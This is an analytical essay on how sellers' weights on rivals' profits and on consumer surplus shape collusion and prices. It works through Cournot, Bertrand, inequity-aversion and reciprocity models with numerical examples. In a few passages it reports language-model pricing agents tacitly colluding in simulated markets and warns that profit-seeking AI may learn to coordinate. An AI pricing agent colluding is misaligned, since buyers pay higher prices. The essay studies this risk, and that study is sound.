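# Concern for rivals versus concern for total welfare as sources of collusion risk

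## Sellers, buyers and what it means to collude

Collusion is cooperation among sellers who would otherwise compete, usually to raise prices. A seller's inclination to collude depends partly on whose gains it values. It may care only about its own profit, or also about how other sellers fare, or about buyers as well. Economists have studied how these preferences affect prices, both in models of firms and in laboratory experiments with people. The question now also applies to software agents that set prices for companies, because whoever trains or instructs such an agent decides, on purpose or by default, whose payoffs it will pursue.

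Much of the thinking about cooperation starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In the standard version, mutual cooperation also gives the highest total for the two players. Nobody outside the game is affected, so if the players came to care about each other and cooperated, they would also maximize total welfare.

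Two sellers in a market can face the same dilemma. Both would earn more if they both limited output to keep the price up, but each would earn even more by selling more while the other held back. Unlike the dilemma's two players, though, the sellers make their extra profit at the expense of a third group, the buyers, who can only choose whether to buy at the going price.

Society therefore has reason to want this dilemma to stay unsolved. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that norms often help people out of a prisoner's dilemma, but that it sometimes makes sense for norms or law to keep them in one. New Rambler Review's *Where Do Norms Come From?* cites antitrust as an example from her work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to classify failures among AI agents. Agents may fail to cooperate when they have the same goal (miscoordination)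 or different goals (conflict). They may also cooperate when others would rather they did not, at the expense of third parties (collusion), and the paper's standard case of this is markets.

### Explicit and tacit collusion

*Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) defines collusion as a coordinated strategy that firms use to increase their joint profits, usually at the expense of consumers. In explicit collusion, the firms communicate about the strategy. *AI and collusion* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a clear case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon Marketplace and then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. In tacit collusion, firms don't need to communicate. Each firm adapts to what it expects the others to do, and prices settle at a high level because every firm expects a price cut to provoke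 retaliation. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a study for the European Commission, points out that tacit collusion need not be "collusion" in the legal sense. Economists use the word because the prices and quantities may look like those of a cartel.

The distinction matters a great deal in court. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and judges usually want evidence that firms communicated. Dorner quotes the judge Stephen Breyer, who reasoned that a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices without regard to how competitors will react, though he did not think tacitly coordinated prices were desirable. In the UK, by contrast, the CMA says it may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without first establishing whether the firms had an understanding, or whether it was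 tacit or explicit.

Collusion is even harder to define for AI agents. Hammond and colleagues note that it may be hard to attribute intent to a simple trading algorithm, and that agents may communicate in ways unlike ours. Price is a more useful measure for studying preferences. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) take this view in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, arguing that high prices harm consumers whatever process inside the seller produced them.

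A supracompetitive price is one above what independent, profit-maximizing sellers would set in a single round of competition. Supracompetitive pricing includes more than collusion in the strict sense, because some definitions of collusion require firms to punish those who deviate. If a seller likes its rival and holds back output for the rival's sake, without any threat, understanding or second round, many economists would hesitate to call that collusion. Buyers would still pay a higher price, so an account of how preferences affect buyers has to cover this case as well as cartels.

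### One market and three benchmarks

The outcome of a single round of competition depends on whether sellers choose quantities or prices. Economists have a basic model for each case. In the first, named after the nineteenth-century French economist Cournot, each seller chooses how much to produce, and the price then settles at the level where buyers will take the combined output. In the second, which Joseph Bertrand proposed in 1883, each seller posts a price and buyers go to the cheaper seller.

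The two models can predict very different prices for the same market. Under Bertrand competition with identical goods, two sellers who share the market at any price above cost each have a reason to cut their price slightly, since the lower price wins all the buyers. The undercutting stops only when price equals cost. Sgroi shows in *Monopoly and Duopoly* that with equal unit costs this is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of prices at which neither seller gains by changing its own. Under Cournot competition, a seller cannot capture the whole market this way. An extra unit of output slightly lowers the price of everything the seller already sells, so each seller stops expanding before price falls to cost.

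A small numerical market makes the comparison exact. Two sellers offer the same good. The price is a minus total output, where a is the price at which demand dries up entirely. Each unit costs c to make, and a − c = 12. Only this difference matters for what follows, so it is simplest to work with the markup, which is price minus unit cost:

markup = 12 − Q, where Q = q₁ + q₂.

Seller 1 earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂). If it takes q₂ as given and cares only about its own profit, its best output is (12 − q₂)/2. Likewise, seller 2's best output is (12 − q₁)/2. Both conditions hold only when each seller produces 4. Total output is then 8, the markup is 4, and each seller earns 16.

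Buyers also gain, and their gain is called consumer surplus. It is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, added up over all purchases. On a graph, it is the triangle between the demand line and the price. The demand line in this market has a slope of one, so the general formula in Sgroi gives an area of half the square of total output. Output of 8 therefore gives buyers a surplus of 32. Total welfare is both sellers' profits plus consumer surplus, here 16 + 16 + 32 = 64.

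At one extreme, the sellers act as a single monopolist and choose Q to maximize Q(12 − Q), which gives Q = 6 and a joint profit of 36. At the other, price equals cost, so buyers take 12 units and the sellers earn nothing.

| Outcome | Total output | Markup | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, with profit split equally | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
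| Selfish competition in quantities | 8 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Price at cost | 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

The proportions do not depend on the gap between a and c being 12. Osborne, in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, uses a gap of 90 and finds outputs of 45, 60 and 90 for monopoly, duopoly and competition, which are 7.5 times those in the table. Osborne uses "competition" for the outcome with price at cost, a stricter standard than the one in the definition of a supracompetitive price. When sellers choose quantities, selfish rivals end up with a markup of 4, so only a higher markup is supracompetitive. When they post prices for identical goods, the selfish markup is zero, and a markup of 4 would be a sign that something had softened competition.

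Moving from selfish quantity competition to monopoly gives the two sellers 4 more in total and takes 14 from buyers. The remaining 10 is the lost value of worthwhile sales that no longer happen. This is why Dorner treats collusion as worse than a transfer from buyers to sellers.

The prisoner's dilemma sits inside these numbers. Let each seller choose between 3 units (half the monopoly output) and 4 units.

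- If both sell 3, each earns 18 and consumer surplus is 18.
- If one sells 4 and the other 3, the first earns 20, the second earns 15, and consumer surplus is 24.5.
- If both sell 4, each earns 16 and consumer surplus is 32.

A selfish seller does better by selling 4 whatever the other does, but both sellers would prefer that both sold 3. A game theorist who looked only at the sellers' payoffs would call selling 3 "cooperate" and selling 4 "defect". When buyers are included, total welfare is highest if both sellers defect.

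If both sellers start at 3 units and one adds a fourth, that seller gains 2, its rival loses 3, and buyers gain 6.5. A seller's preferences depend on how much weight, if any, it gives each of these three effects.

### Whose payoffs the seller counts

The simplest seller cares only about its own profit. Examples are the profit-maximizing firm in economics textbooks and an AI agent whose only instruction is to earn as much as it can.

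A second group of preferences includes concern for the other sellers but for no one else. Researchers who train several learning agents together often use a team reward, in which every agent receives the sum or the average of all the agents' payoffs. If the agents are sellers, each one then pursues joint profit. Social value orientation is a graded version of this. It measures how a person or agent trades its own payoff against a co-player's, often as an angle, where zero degrees means that the agent cares only about itself and 45 degrees means that it gives both payoffs equal weight. Inequity aversion also belongs in this group. An inequity-averse seller dislikes earning less than others, or more than others, or both, so its attitude to a rival's profit depends on who is ahead. Hammond and colleagues list inequity aversion among the "cooperative dispositions" that have improved cooperation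 in social dilemmas, a family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. In those games, the agents that cooperate are typically also the ones that benefit.

Sellers in the third group care about buyers. Such a seller might weigh everyone's gains equally and so try to maximize total welfare, as economists often assume a state-owned firm does. Or it might care about its own profit and its customers' surplus but not its rival's profit, which is one way to model a firm that professes social responsibility.

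Apart from inequity aversion, one formula covers all of these. Seller 1 maximizes

U₁ = π₁ + λπ₂ + θCS,

where π₁ and π₂ are the two sellers' profits and CS is consumer surplus. The weight λ is concern for rivals: how much seller 1 values one unit of the rival's profit, relative to one unit of its own. The weight θ is concern for consumers, measured in the same way. A selfish seller has λ = θ = 0. A team reward sets λ = 1 and θ = 0, and a social value orientation between zero and 45 degrees corresponds to some λ between 0 and 1. Equal concern for everyone is λ = θ = 1. Inequity aversion does not fit a single λ, because the weight on the rival's profit is positive when the seller is ahead and negative when it is behind.

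The formula assigns a value to each benchmark:

| What the seller maximizes | Monopoly | Selfish competition | Price at cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit (λ = 0, θ = 0) | 18 | 16 | 0 |
| Both sellers' profits (λ = 1, θ = 0) | 36 | 32 | 0 |
| Total welfare (λ = 1, θ = 1) | 54 | 64 | 72 |

The first two rows rank the outcomes identically. A selfish seller would also like the market to end up at the monopoly price, but it is tempted to add a unit because doing so gains it 2. Concern for the rival weakens that temptation, since the extra unit costs the rival 3. Concern for buyers changes which outcome the seller wants. Everyday words such as "prosocial" or "cooperative" could fairly describe an agent with either kind of concern, so they do not distinguish the two.

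A ranking of outcomes is not enough to predict which one will occur, because each seller controls only its own output or price and has to anticipate the other's.

### Selfish sellers can collude too

Selfish sellers can still be a risk to buyers. In a single round they would give in to the temptation to sell more, but most real sellers meet repeatedly. Ivaldi and colleagues describe the simplest way for purely profit-seeking firms to keep prices high under those conditions. Each firm holds to the high price as long as the others do, and if anyone undercuts it, all return to ordinary competition. The arrangement lasts if a cheat would lose more in future profit than it gains immediately, and if the other firms would find it in their interest to retaliate. Sellers therefore have to put enough weight on the future. Hammond and colleagues also count patience among the cooperative dispositions,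 and in a market it benefits the sellers.

The theory shows that high prices can last once firms reach them, but Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that it is little help in predicting whether a given industry will reach them, so evidence is needed for that. Hammond and colleagues cite the German retail gasoline market, where margins in markets with two competing stations rose by 28% with the adoption of pricing algorithms. In 2021 Dorner still thought it unlikely that self-learning algorithms could collude in real, complex markets. Language models have since tended to collude in simulated markets. Keppo and colleagues used instructions to vary how far ahead their language-model sellers looked, and found that even a patient seller facing a short-sighted one ended up with prices about 10% above the competitive level. The CMA now warns businesses that an advanced system with the goal of maximizing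 profit may learn to coordinate even if no human intended it.

The risk of high prices is thus already above zero when λ and θ are both zero, and the question is how each weight changes it. A preference can change the price sellers choose in a single round. In repeated play, it can also change how much a seller gains by undercutting and how willing it is to punish a rival that undercuts. These effects can oppose each other. A seller that cares about its rival has less reason to undercut, but its threat of punishment may also be a weaker deterrent.

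## A single round of competition when firms value rivals' profits or consumers' gains

Sellers who meet only once have no future profit to protect and no way to punish each other. Any difference between their price and the price selfish sellers would charge must therefore come from what they value.

### From sympathy to a measure of collusion

The economist Francis Edgeworth introduced the weight λ in a footnote to *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). Edgeworth was studying bargains whose terms competition does not settle, such as one between a single employer and a single worker. Self-interest narrows the possible agreements to what Edgeworth called the contract curve, the agreements that no change could improve for both parties, but it does not determine which of them the parties reach. In the footnote, Edgeworth supposed that each party also feels some sympathy for the other, and so maximizes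 its own utility plus λ times the other's. Edgeworth called λ the "coefficient of effective sympathy" and thought it already operated in domestic contracts. As sympathy grows, the contract curve shrinks toward the agreement that maximizes the parties' total utility.

Unlike Edgeworth's employer and worker, who are on opposite sides of a trade, two competing sellers are on the same side, and the buyers are not party to their agreement. If the sellers' utilities are their profits, the agreement that maximizes their total utility is the monopoly outcome, with a joint profit of 36 in the running example.

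Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot brought concern for rivals' profits into duopoly theory in 1973 as the "coefficient of cooperation". Escrihuela-Villar (2015), in *A Note on the Equivalence of the Conjectural Variations Solution and the Coefficient of Cooperation*, sets out the version for any number of firms, in which each firm maximizes its own profit plus a weighted average of its rivals' profits. A weight (λ) of zero gives ordinary Cournot competition, and a high enough weight gives monopoly. Economists often read the values in between as imperfect collusion, and some justify them as shorthand for an unmodeled repeated game. On that reading, λ measures how far firms collude, whether or not they care about their rivals.

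More recent work mostly derives λ from share ownership, since an investor who owns parts of two competitors gains little when one takes business from the other. López and Vives (2017), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, equate their weight on rivals' profits with Edgeworth's coefficient and let it range from 0 (independent firms) to 1 (a cartel). *Free entry* (2024) reports an average "Edgeworth sympathy coefficient" for the 1,500 largest US firms, calculated from institutional shareholding records.

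*The Effect of Strategic Firm Objectives on Competition* (2015) includes consumer surplus and the rival's profit in a duopolist's objective, alongside its own profit, so one model covers public, socially concerned and partially cooperating firms. In *Should partially cooperating firms care for consumers?*, Ohnishi (2026) starts with two firms that already value part of each other's profit and lets each decide whether to value consumer surplus too.

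### Two sellers with the same weights

In the running example, suppose seller 1 slightly increases its output. For each unit added, the effects on the three parties are as follows:

- its own profit changes by 12 − 2q₁ − q₂, which is the markup on the new unit minus the price cut on the units it already sells;
- the rival loses q₂, because the price falls on everything the rival sells;
- buyers gain q₁ + q₂, because the price falls on everything they buy.

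The seller stops expanding when these effects, multiplied by the weights it gives them, add up to zero:

12 − 2q₁ − q₂ − λq₂ + θ(q₁ + q₂) = 0.

If both sellers have the same weights and produce the same amount q, this becomes 12 − (3 + λ − 2θ)q = 0, and therefore

q = 12/(3 + λ − 2θ).

The markup is 12 minus twice that amount.

| λ (rival) | θ (consumers) | Output of each seller | Markup | Profit of each seller | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
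|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.43 | 5.14 | 17.63 | 23.51 | 58.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 | 46.08 | 69.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

Partial concern for the rival causes most of the harm that full concern would. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 increases the markup by 1.14, more than half of the increase that would bring it to the monopoly level. The sellers together gain about 3.3, and buyers lose about 8.5.

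Two sellers with λ = 0.5 and θ = 0.25 charge exactly the selfish price because their concern for each other and their concern for customers cancel out. An observer with only price data would take both for ordinary profit-maximizers. A high price is also ambiguous, because it could come from concern for rivals or from selfish firms' expectations that their rivals will react, as in an older model. Escrihuela-Villar proves that the two lead to the same outputs when identical firms choose quantities. In the duopoly, λ = 0.5 is equivalent to a selfish seller's belief that its rival will add half a unit for every unit the seller adds.

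If each seller gives its rival's profit and its customers' gains the same weight, however small, the price is lower than selfish sellers would charge. This is because buyers gain from a price cut on all units, while the rival loses only on the units it sells. Concern for others raises the price only if the weight on the rival's profit, λ, is more than twice the weight on customers' gains, θ.

When λ = 1, the two sellers have identical objectives. Both want total output to be 6 (if θ = 0) or 12 (if θ = 1), and neither cares which of them produces it, so any split of that total is an equilibrium. The table shows the equal split.

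*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) analyses the same market in different terms. It measures the smallest multiple of everyone's combined payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the best joint outcome an equilibrium. For Cournot competition, that multiple is infinite. Adding α times the combined payoff is equivalent to setting λ = α/(1 + α), which is always below 1, and output falls to the joint optimum only at λ = 1. The paper defines "social welfare" as the sum of the players' payoffs, and the players are all sellers, so its social optimum is the monopoly output. Buyers therefore benefit from the selfishness it measures. A large finite α would still bring output close to the monopoly level. With α = 9, for example, λ is 0.9 and the markup is 5.85.

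### More than two sellers

With n identical sellers, each giving weight λ to every rival's profit, the same steps lead to

q = 12/(n + 1 + λ(n − 1) − θn).

Selfish sellers would each produce 12/(n + 1). The price is therefore above the selfish level exactly when λ(n − 1) is greater than θn. Concern for consumers offsets concern for rivals when θ equals λ(n − 1)/n.

| Sellers | Selfish markup | Markup with λ = 0.5, θ = 0 | θ that offsets λ = 0.5 |
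|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.14 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.80 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 4.26 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 4.03 | 0.495 |

The offsetting weight rises with the number of sellers because rivals bear a larger share of the revenue lost to a price cut. When one seller expands and the price falls, buyers gain on all n sellers' output, and rivals lose on the output of the other n − 1. The difference is the expanding seller's own share of the market. In a duopoly that share is half, so buyers gain twice what the rival loses, and the weight on buyers' gains need only be half the weight on the rival's profits. With a hundred sellers, the gain and the loss are nearly equal, so the two weights must be nearly equal too.

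The third column is perhaps more worrying. Competition authorities usually welcome entry because it lowers prices, as it does among selfish sellers. But if every seller gives half weight to every other seller's profit, no amount of entry brings the markup below 4, the level two selfish sellers would reach. With λ = 1, the markup stays at 6 for any number of sellers.

This assumes that the weight applies to each rival separately. In Escrihuela-Villar's version, it applies to the rivals' average profit. If that weight stays fixed as the number of sellers grows, the weight on each rival shrinks, and so does the consumer weight needed to offset it. The two versions are easy to confuse when writing down a reward. An agent that receives its own profit plus the average of its rivals' profits has λ = 1/(n − 1), which is small in a large market. An agent that receives the average profit of all sellers,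 including itself, has λ = 1 in a market of any size, because averaging divides its own profit and each rival's by the same number.

### One seller cares and the other is selfish

Sellers can have different preferences. Suppose seller 1 has the weights in the table below, seller 2 is selfish, and each correctly anticipates the other's output. Seller 2 then produces 6 − q₁/2.

| Seller 1's weights | Output of seller 1 | Output of seller 2 | Markup | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 | Consumer surplus |
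|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, θ = 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| λ = 0.5, θ = 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.52 | 23.04 | 25.92 |
| λ = 1, θ = 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 18 |
| λ = 0.5, θ = 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 | 40.5 |
| λ = 1, θ = 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

With λ = 1 and θ = 0, seller 1 stops producing. It aims for a total output of 6, which maximizes joint profit. If both sellers start at 4, seller 1 cuts its output to 2. The selfish seller's best reply is 5, so seller 1 cuts to 1, and so on until seller 1 makes nothing and its rival makes 6. Buyers then pay the full monopoly price, just as they would if both sellers had λ = 1. The harm is smaller in a larger market. With two selfish rivals, a seller with λ = 1 also stops producing, but the markup rises only from 3 to 4, as it would if a firm left the market.

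A seller that weighs everyone equally, with λ = θ = 1, does the reverse. It wants total output to be 12. If both sellers start at 4, it expands to 8 and the rival cuts back to 2. These adjustments continue until seller 1 supplies the whole market. One such seller is enough to bring the price down to cost, even though the other still maximizes its own profit.

Both results rest on two assumptions. The first is that unit cost is constant and the same for both sellers, so total cost doesn't depend on who produces. If unit cost rose with output, as it does in many models of state-owned firms, concentrating production in one seller would be wasteful, and neither kind of seller would go so far. The second is that capacity is sufficient. Seller 1 has to triple its selfish output to supply the market at cost. If it could make only 8 units, the rival would make 2 and the markup would be 2, still half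 the selfish level.

The middle rows bear on whether such preferences would survive among firms that need to make a profit. Putting half weight on the rival's profit alone costs seller 1 more than a quarter of its own. Putting half weight on everyone's gains raises seller 1's profit from 16 to 18, because the rival expects it to produce a lot and so produces less. That advantage disappears if the rival does not know, or does not believe, what seller 1 values.

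### Valuing buyers and ignoring rivals

Sellers who care about consumers and give rivals no weight can help buyers without raising total welfare, because they may make units that are worth less to buyers than they cost to produce. In a duopoly with λ = 0, the markup falls to zero at θ = 0.5 and becomes negative above that. With θ = 0.75, each seller makes 8 units and sells them at 4 below cost (assuming that unit cost is more than 4, so that the price stays positive). Consumer surplus rises to 128, but each seller loses 32, so total welfare is 64, the same as under selfish competition.

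These sellers would price below cost even though they value a unit of their own profit more than a unit of consumer surplus, because part of the buyers' gain comes from the rival. When the price is at cost and each sells 6, lowering the price by a small amount gives buyers 12 times that amount, 6 from the seller and 6 from its rival. At a weight of 0.75, the seller counts the buyers' gain as 9, which is more than its own loss of 6, and it ignores the rival's loss. With n sellers, the markup turns negative once the consumer weight θ exceeds 1/n, so ten sellers would price below cost at a weight just over 0.1.

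Concern for rivals helps keep the price from falling below cost. In the duopoly, the price goes below cost only if θ is greater than (1 + λ)/2. A seller with λ = θ = 1 stops cutting its price at cost because it also counts its rival's losses. A selfish rival has a similar effect, since it withdraws once the price reaches cost and leaves the other seller to bear any further loss alone. If only one of the two sellers values consumers' gains, it will not sell below cost unless θ is greater than 1.

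### Sellers who set prices

Sgroi's result for identical goods, that price competition between selfish sellers drives the markup to zero, still holds when sellers care about their rivals' profits, as long as λ is below 1. A seller that undercuts slightly gains about as much profit as its rival loses, so it still prefers to undercut at every price above cost. At λ = 1 (and θ = 0), the seller no longer gains from taking the rival's customers, and any common markup from 0 to 6 can be an equilibrium.

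Most real products differ at least a little, which means that a seller who raises its price keeps some of its customers. To compare the two kinds of competition, suppose that each seller sells 12 minus twice its own markup plus its rival's markup. For every two units of sales that a seller loses by raising its price, the rival picks up one. Economists call this share, here one half, the diversion ratio. If seller 1 raises its markup by a small amount, its own profit changes at a rate of q₁ − 2m₁, the rival gains m₂, and buyers lose q₁. When both sellers have the same weights, the markup is

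m = 12(1 − θ)/(3 − λ − θ).

| λ | θ | Markup when sellers choose quantities of identical goods | Markup when sellers set prices of differentiated goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.14 | 4.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.75 | −4 | 1.33 |

As before, concern for the rival raises prices and concern for consumers lowers them. The consumer weight that offsets λ is now λ times the diversion ratio, which is the share of a firm's lost sales that goes to its rival, or to all its rivals combined if there are several. The threshold is still λ/2 only because the diversion ratio in this example is one half. As products become closer substitutes, the diversion ratio approaches one and the offsetting weight approaches λ, much as it did when the number of sellers grew.

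Not all of the extreme results hold here. Sellers that value consumers' gains but not rivals' profits now price below cost only if θ is greater than 1, because a price cut comes out of the seller's own profit and leaves the rival's price unchanged. The effects are also milder when only one seller has these concerns and its rival is selfish. A seller with λ = 1 and θ = 0 stays in the market and raises its markup from 4 to 5.14, and the rival raises its markup to 4.29. A seller with λ = θ = 1 lowers its markup to 1.71, and the rival lowers its markup to 3.43. The first seller does not cut its price all the way to cost because that would draw buyers away from the rival's product, whose sales also create value.

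Concern for rivals can even help buyers if sellers also choose how much to spend on lowering their costs. In López and Vives's model, one firm's research partly benefits its competitors, and a firm with a positive λ, unlike a selfish one, takes that benefit into account. If spillovers are small, a higher λ reduces both research and output, provided that demand is not too convex. If spillovers are moderate, research rises but output still falls. Output rises as well, and buyers gain, only if spillovers are large, and typically only in markets that are not too concentrated. López and Vives find similar results for price competition with differentiated products. They also find that the case for a positive λ is much weaker under a consumer surplus standard than under a total welfare standard.

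## Firms that dislike unequal profits

An inequity-averse seller competes less aggressively against a less profitable rival and more aggressively against a more profitable one, so its effect on buyers is harder to predict than if it had a fixed λ. People in experiments often show this attitude. They give money to someone who has less than they do, and some will pay to take money away from someone who has more.

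### Two weights instead of one

The standard model of this attitude comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). With two sellers, it gives seller 1 the utility

U₁ = π₁ − α·max(π₂ − π₁, 0) − β·max(π₁ − π₂, 0).

Seller 1 loses α in utility for every unit it earns less than its rival, and β for every unit it earns more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They also keep β below 1, since someone with β = 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. At β = 0.5, the player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other. They set no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind would give up a dollar to cost the other player 1.25 dollars. Researchers have since built this utility function into rewards for learning agents and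 estimated α and β for language models.

A seller that earns more than its rival maximizes (1 − β)π₁ + βπ₂, which leads to the same choices as putting a weight of λ = β/(1 − β) on the rival's profit. A seller that earns less maximizes (1 + α)π₁ − απ₂, which is equivalent to a negative weight, λ = −α/(1 + α).

In the running example, suppose both sellers produce q and the price is above cost. If seller 1 adds a little output, its own profit changes at a rate of 12 − 3q, its rival's falls at a rate of q, and seller 1 moves ahead. It has no reason to do this if

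(1 − β)(12 − 3q) − βq ≤ 0, which means q ≥ 12(1 − β)/(3 − 2β).

If seller 1 cuts its output instead, it falls behind. It has no reason to do that if

(1 + α)(12 − 3q) + αq ≥ 0, which means q ≤ 12(1 + α)/(3 + 2α).

Any common output between these two limits is an equilibrium.

| α | β | Lowest output of each seller | Highest markup | Highest output of each seller | Lowest markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
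| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 4.29 | 3.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 5.14 | 1.71 |

With β = 0.5, two sellers can sustain the monopoly price in a single round, without any threat. If both make 3 units and one adds a fourth, it earns 20 and its rival earns 15. Subtracting half of the gap of 5 leaves the seller with a payoff of 17.5, less than the 18 it had before. At β = 0.75, the sellers could get stuck at 2 units each, with a price above the monopoly level and no more profit than they would earn by competing selfishly.

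The same sellers could also end up with a price below the one selfish sellers would reach. With α = 0.5, there is an equilibrium in which each makes 4.5 units and earns 13.5. A selfish seller would cut back to 3.75 units and earn 14.06. But the cut would also raise its rival's profit to 16.9, and an inequity-averse seller would rather both earn 13.5.

Both results have the same cause. When profits are equal, any change in one seller's output makes them unequal, so within the range each seller's best reply is to copy the other. Inequity aversion removes the incentive for sellers to return to 4 units, as selfish sellers would, and the price then depends on what each seller expects the other to do. Both sellers earn most at 3 units each, so both gain if each expects the other to produce 3. Anything that helps them form that expectation, such as a conversation or a published price recommendation,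 could be enough to raise the price.

Inequity aversion usually cannot keep prices above cost when sellers post prices for identical goods. *Reciprocity, Inequity Aversion, and Oligopolistic Competition* (Santos-Pinto, 2007) shows that it can do so only if each of the n sellers has a β of at least 1 − 1/n. In a duopoly, a seller that undercuts its rival doubles its own profit and leaves the rival with none, and it is willing to do so unless its β is at least 0.5.

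### Laboratory markets with two sellers and with more

In Cournot experiments, some groups produce more than theory predicts for selfish sellers, and others produce less. İriş and Santos-Pinto (2014), in *Experimental Cournot oligopoly and inequity aversion*, argue that inequity aversion can explain this because it allows for both outcomes. They also use it to explain why the number of sellers matters so much. A review they cite, by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, found that collusion sometimes occurs with two sellers and very rarely with more. Markets with four or more sellers usually end up near the selfish outcome, and some are even more competitive.

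They explain that the least averse seller sets the limits. The seller with the smallest β determines how far output can fall, and the one with the smallest α determines how far it can rise. (One remark in the paper says the most compassionate player sets the lower limit, but the formula and proof imply that the least compassionate does.) A single selfish seller is therefore enough to return the whole market to the selfish price. By contrast, when a seller with λ = 1 faced a selfish rival, it withdrew and buyers paid the monopoly price. An inequity-averse seller would not withdraw, because it would then earn less than its rival.

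With more sellers, it is more likely that at least one cares little about inequality. İriş and Santos-Pinto suppose that each seller's α and β are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The smallest of n such draws averages 1/(n + 1). In the running example with n sellers, the highest equilibrium markup is 12/(1 + n(1 − β)), where β is the least averse seller's. If this β equals the average smallest draw, two sellers could get 57% of the way from the selfish markup to the monopoly markup, three could get 23%, and four only 13%. This steep decline fits the experiments fairly well.

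Part of the decline would occur even if no seller were selfish, because Fehr and Schmidt's model averages the profit gaps over all the other players, so each rival counts for less in a larger group. Three sellers need a β of at least 2/3 to sustain the monopoly price, and four need at least 3/4.

The fit is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that allows almost any duopoly price from near cost to the monopoly price is hard to contradict. In an experiment that İriş and Santos-Pinto cite, Charles Holt found collusion only when the same people stayed together throughout. When people were randomly rematched, the prediction that assumes selfish players did well. People presumably dislike inequality equally in both arrangements, so repetition must matter too, either because it allows punishment or because it helps people settle on what to expect from each other.

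Markets where sellers have different costs provide a sharper test. Two sellers that wanted to maximize joint profit would leave production to the one with lower costs. Sellers with strong enough inequity aversion would instead choose outputs that equalize their profits, even though the higher-cost seller would then make units that the other could make for less. In a 20-round duopoly experiment by Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich, players often aimed for equal profits. It is less clear whether companies would do the same. İriş and Santos-Pinto cite an experiment in which teams playing firms showed less inequity aversion than individuals did.

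### Kindness and retaliation

The Fehr-Schmidt function depends only on who earns what. People also respond to how they think others are treating them, a tendency economists call reciprocity. In Santos-Pinto's model, each manager has an idea of how much output would be fair for a rival to produce. The manager sees a rival that produces less than this as kind and puts a positive weight on its profit, but sees one that produces more as unkind and puts a negative weight on its profit.

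In a single round, sellers who expect cartel-like restraint from each other can end up producing more than sellers who expect less restraint. Suppose that each seller in the running example thinks 5 units is fair, and that its weight on the rival's profit rises by 0.2 for every unit the rival produces below that level and falls by 0.2 for every unit above it. Both then make 3.68 units, each regards the other as generous, and the markup is 4.65. If they instead think 3 units is fair, which is the output of a cartel member, each resents the other for exceeding it. Both then make 4.42 units, and buyers benefit because the markup falls to 3.17.

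*Tacit Collusion under Fairness and Reciprocity* (İriş and Santos-Pinto, 2013) extends this kind of preference to sellers who set prices repeatedly. The weight a seller puts on a rival's profit depends on the price it expects from that rival. The critical discount factor is the lowest weight on future profit at which a seller prefers keeping to the collusive price over undercutting it. If sellers see collusive prices as kind and don't see punishment prices as kind, this factor is always lower for reciprocal sellers than for selfish ones.

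They illustrate the mechanism with a prisoner's dilemma, and the choice between 3 and 4 units is an example of one. A selfish seller that adds a fourth unit gains 2 immediately but loses 2 in every later round, because both sellers then make 4 forever. Its critical discount factor is therefore 0.5. Suppose instead that each seller puts a weight of 0.2 on the profit of a rival it expects to make 3 units, and −0.2 on the profit of a rival it expects to make 4.

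- Keeping to 3 units is worth 18 + 0.2 × 18 = 21.6 per round.
- Adding a unit is worth 20 + 0.2 × 15 = 23 in the round when it happens, so the temptation falls from 2 to 1.4.
- Each later round is worth only 16 − 0.2 × 16 = 12.8, so the loss per round rises from 2 to 8.8.

The critical discount factor falls to 0.14. Most of the loss of 8.8 is lost goodwill, which managers may not feel so strongly. Even if only the lost money counted, the smaller temptation would bring the critical discount factor down to 0.41. Sellers free to choose any output would also retaliate by producing more than 4 units each, so the punishment would make them lose more money.

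Buyers would gain from such a price war, but if the threat works, the war never happens and buyers pay the collusive price indefinitely. İriş and Santos-Pinto contrast this with earlier work in which the customers cared about fairness. A monopolist facing such customers does better by charging less than the usual monopoly price.

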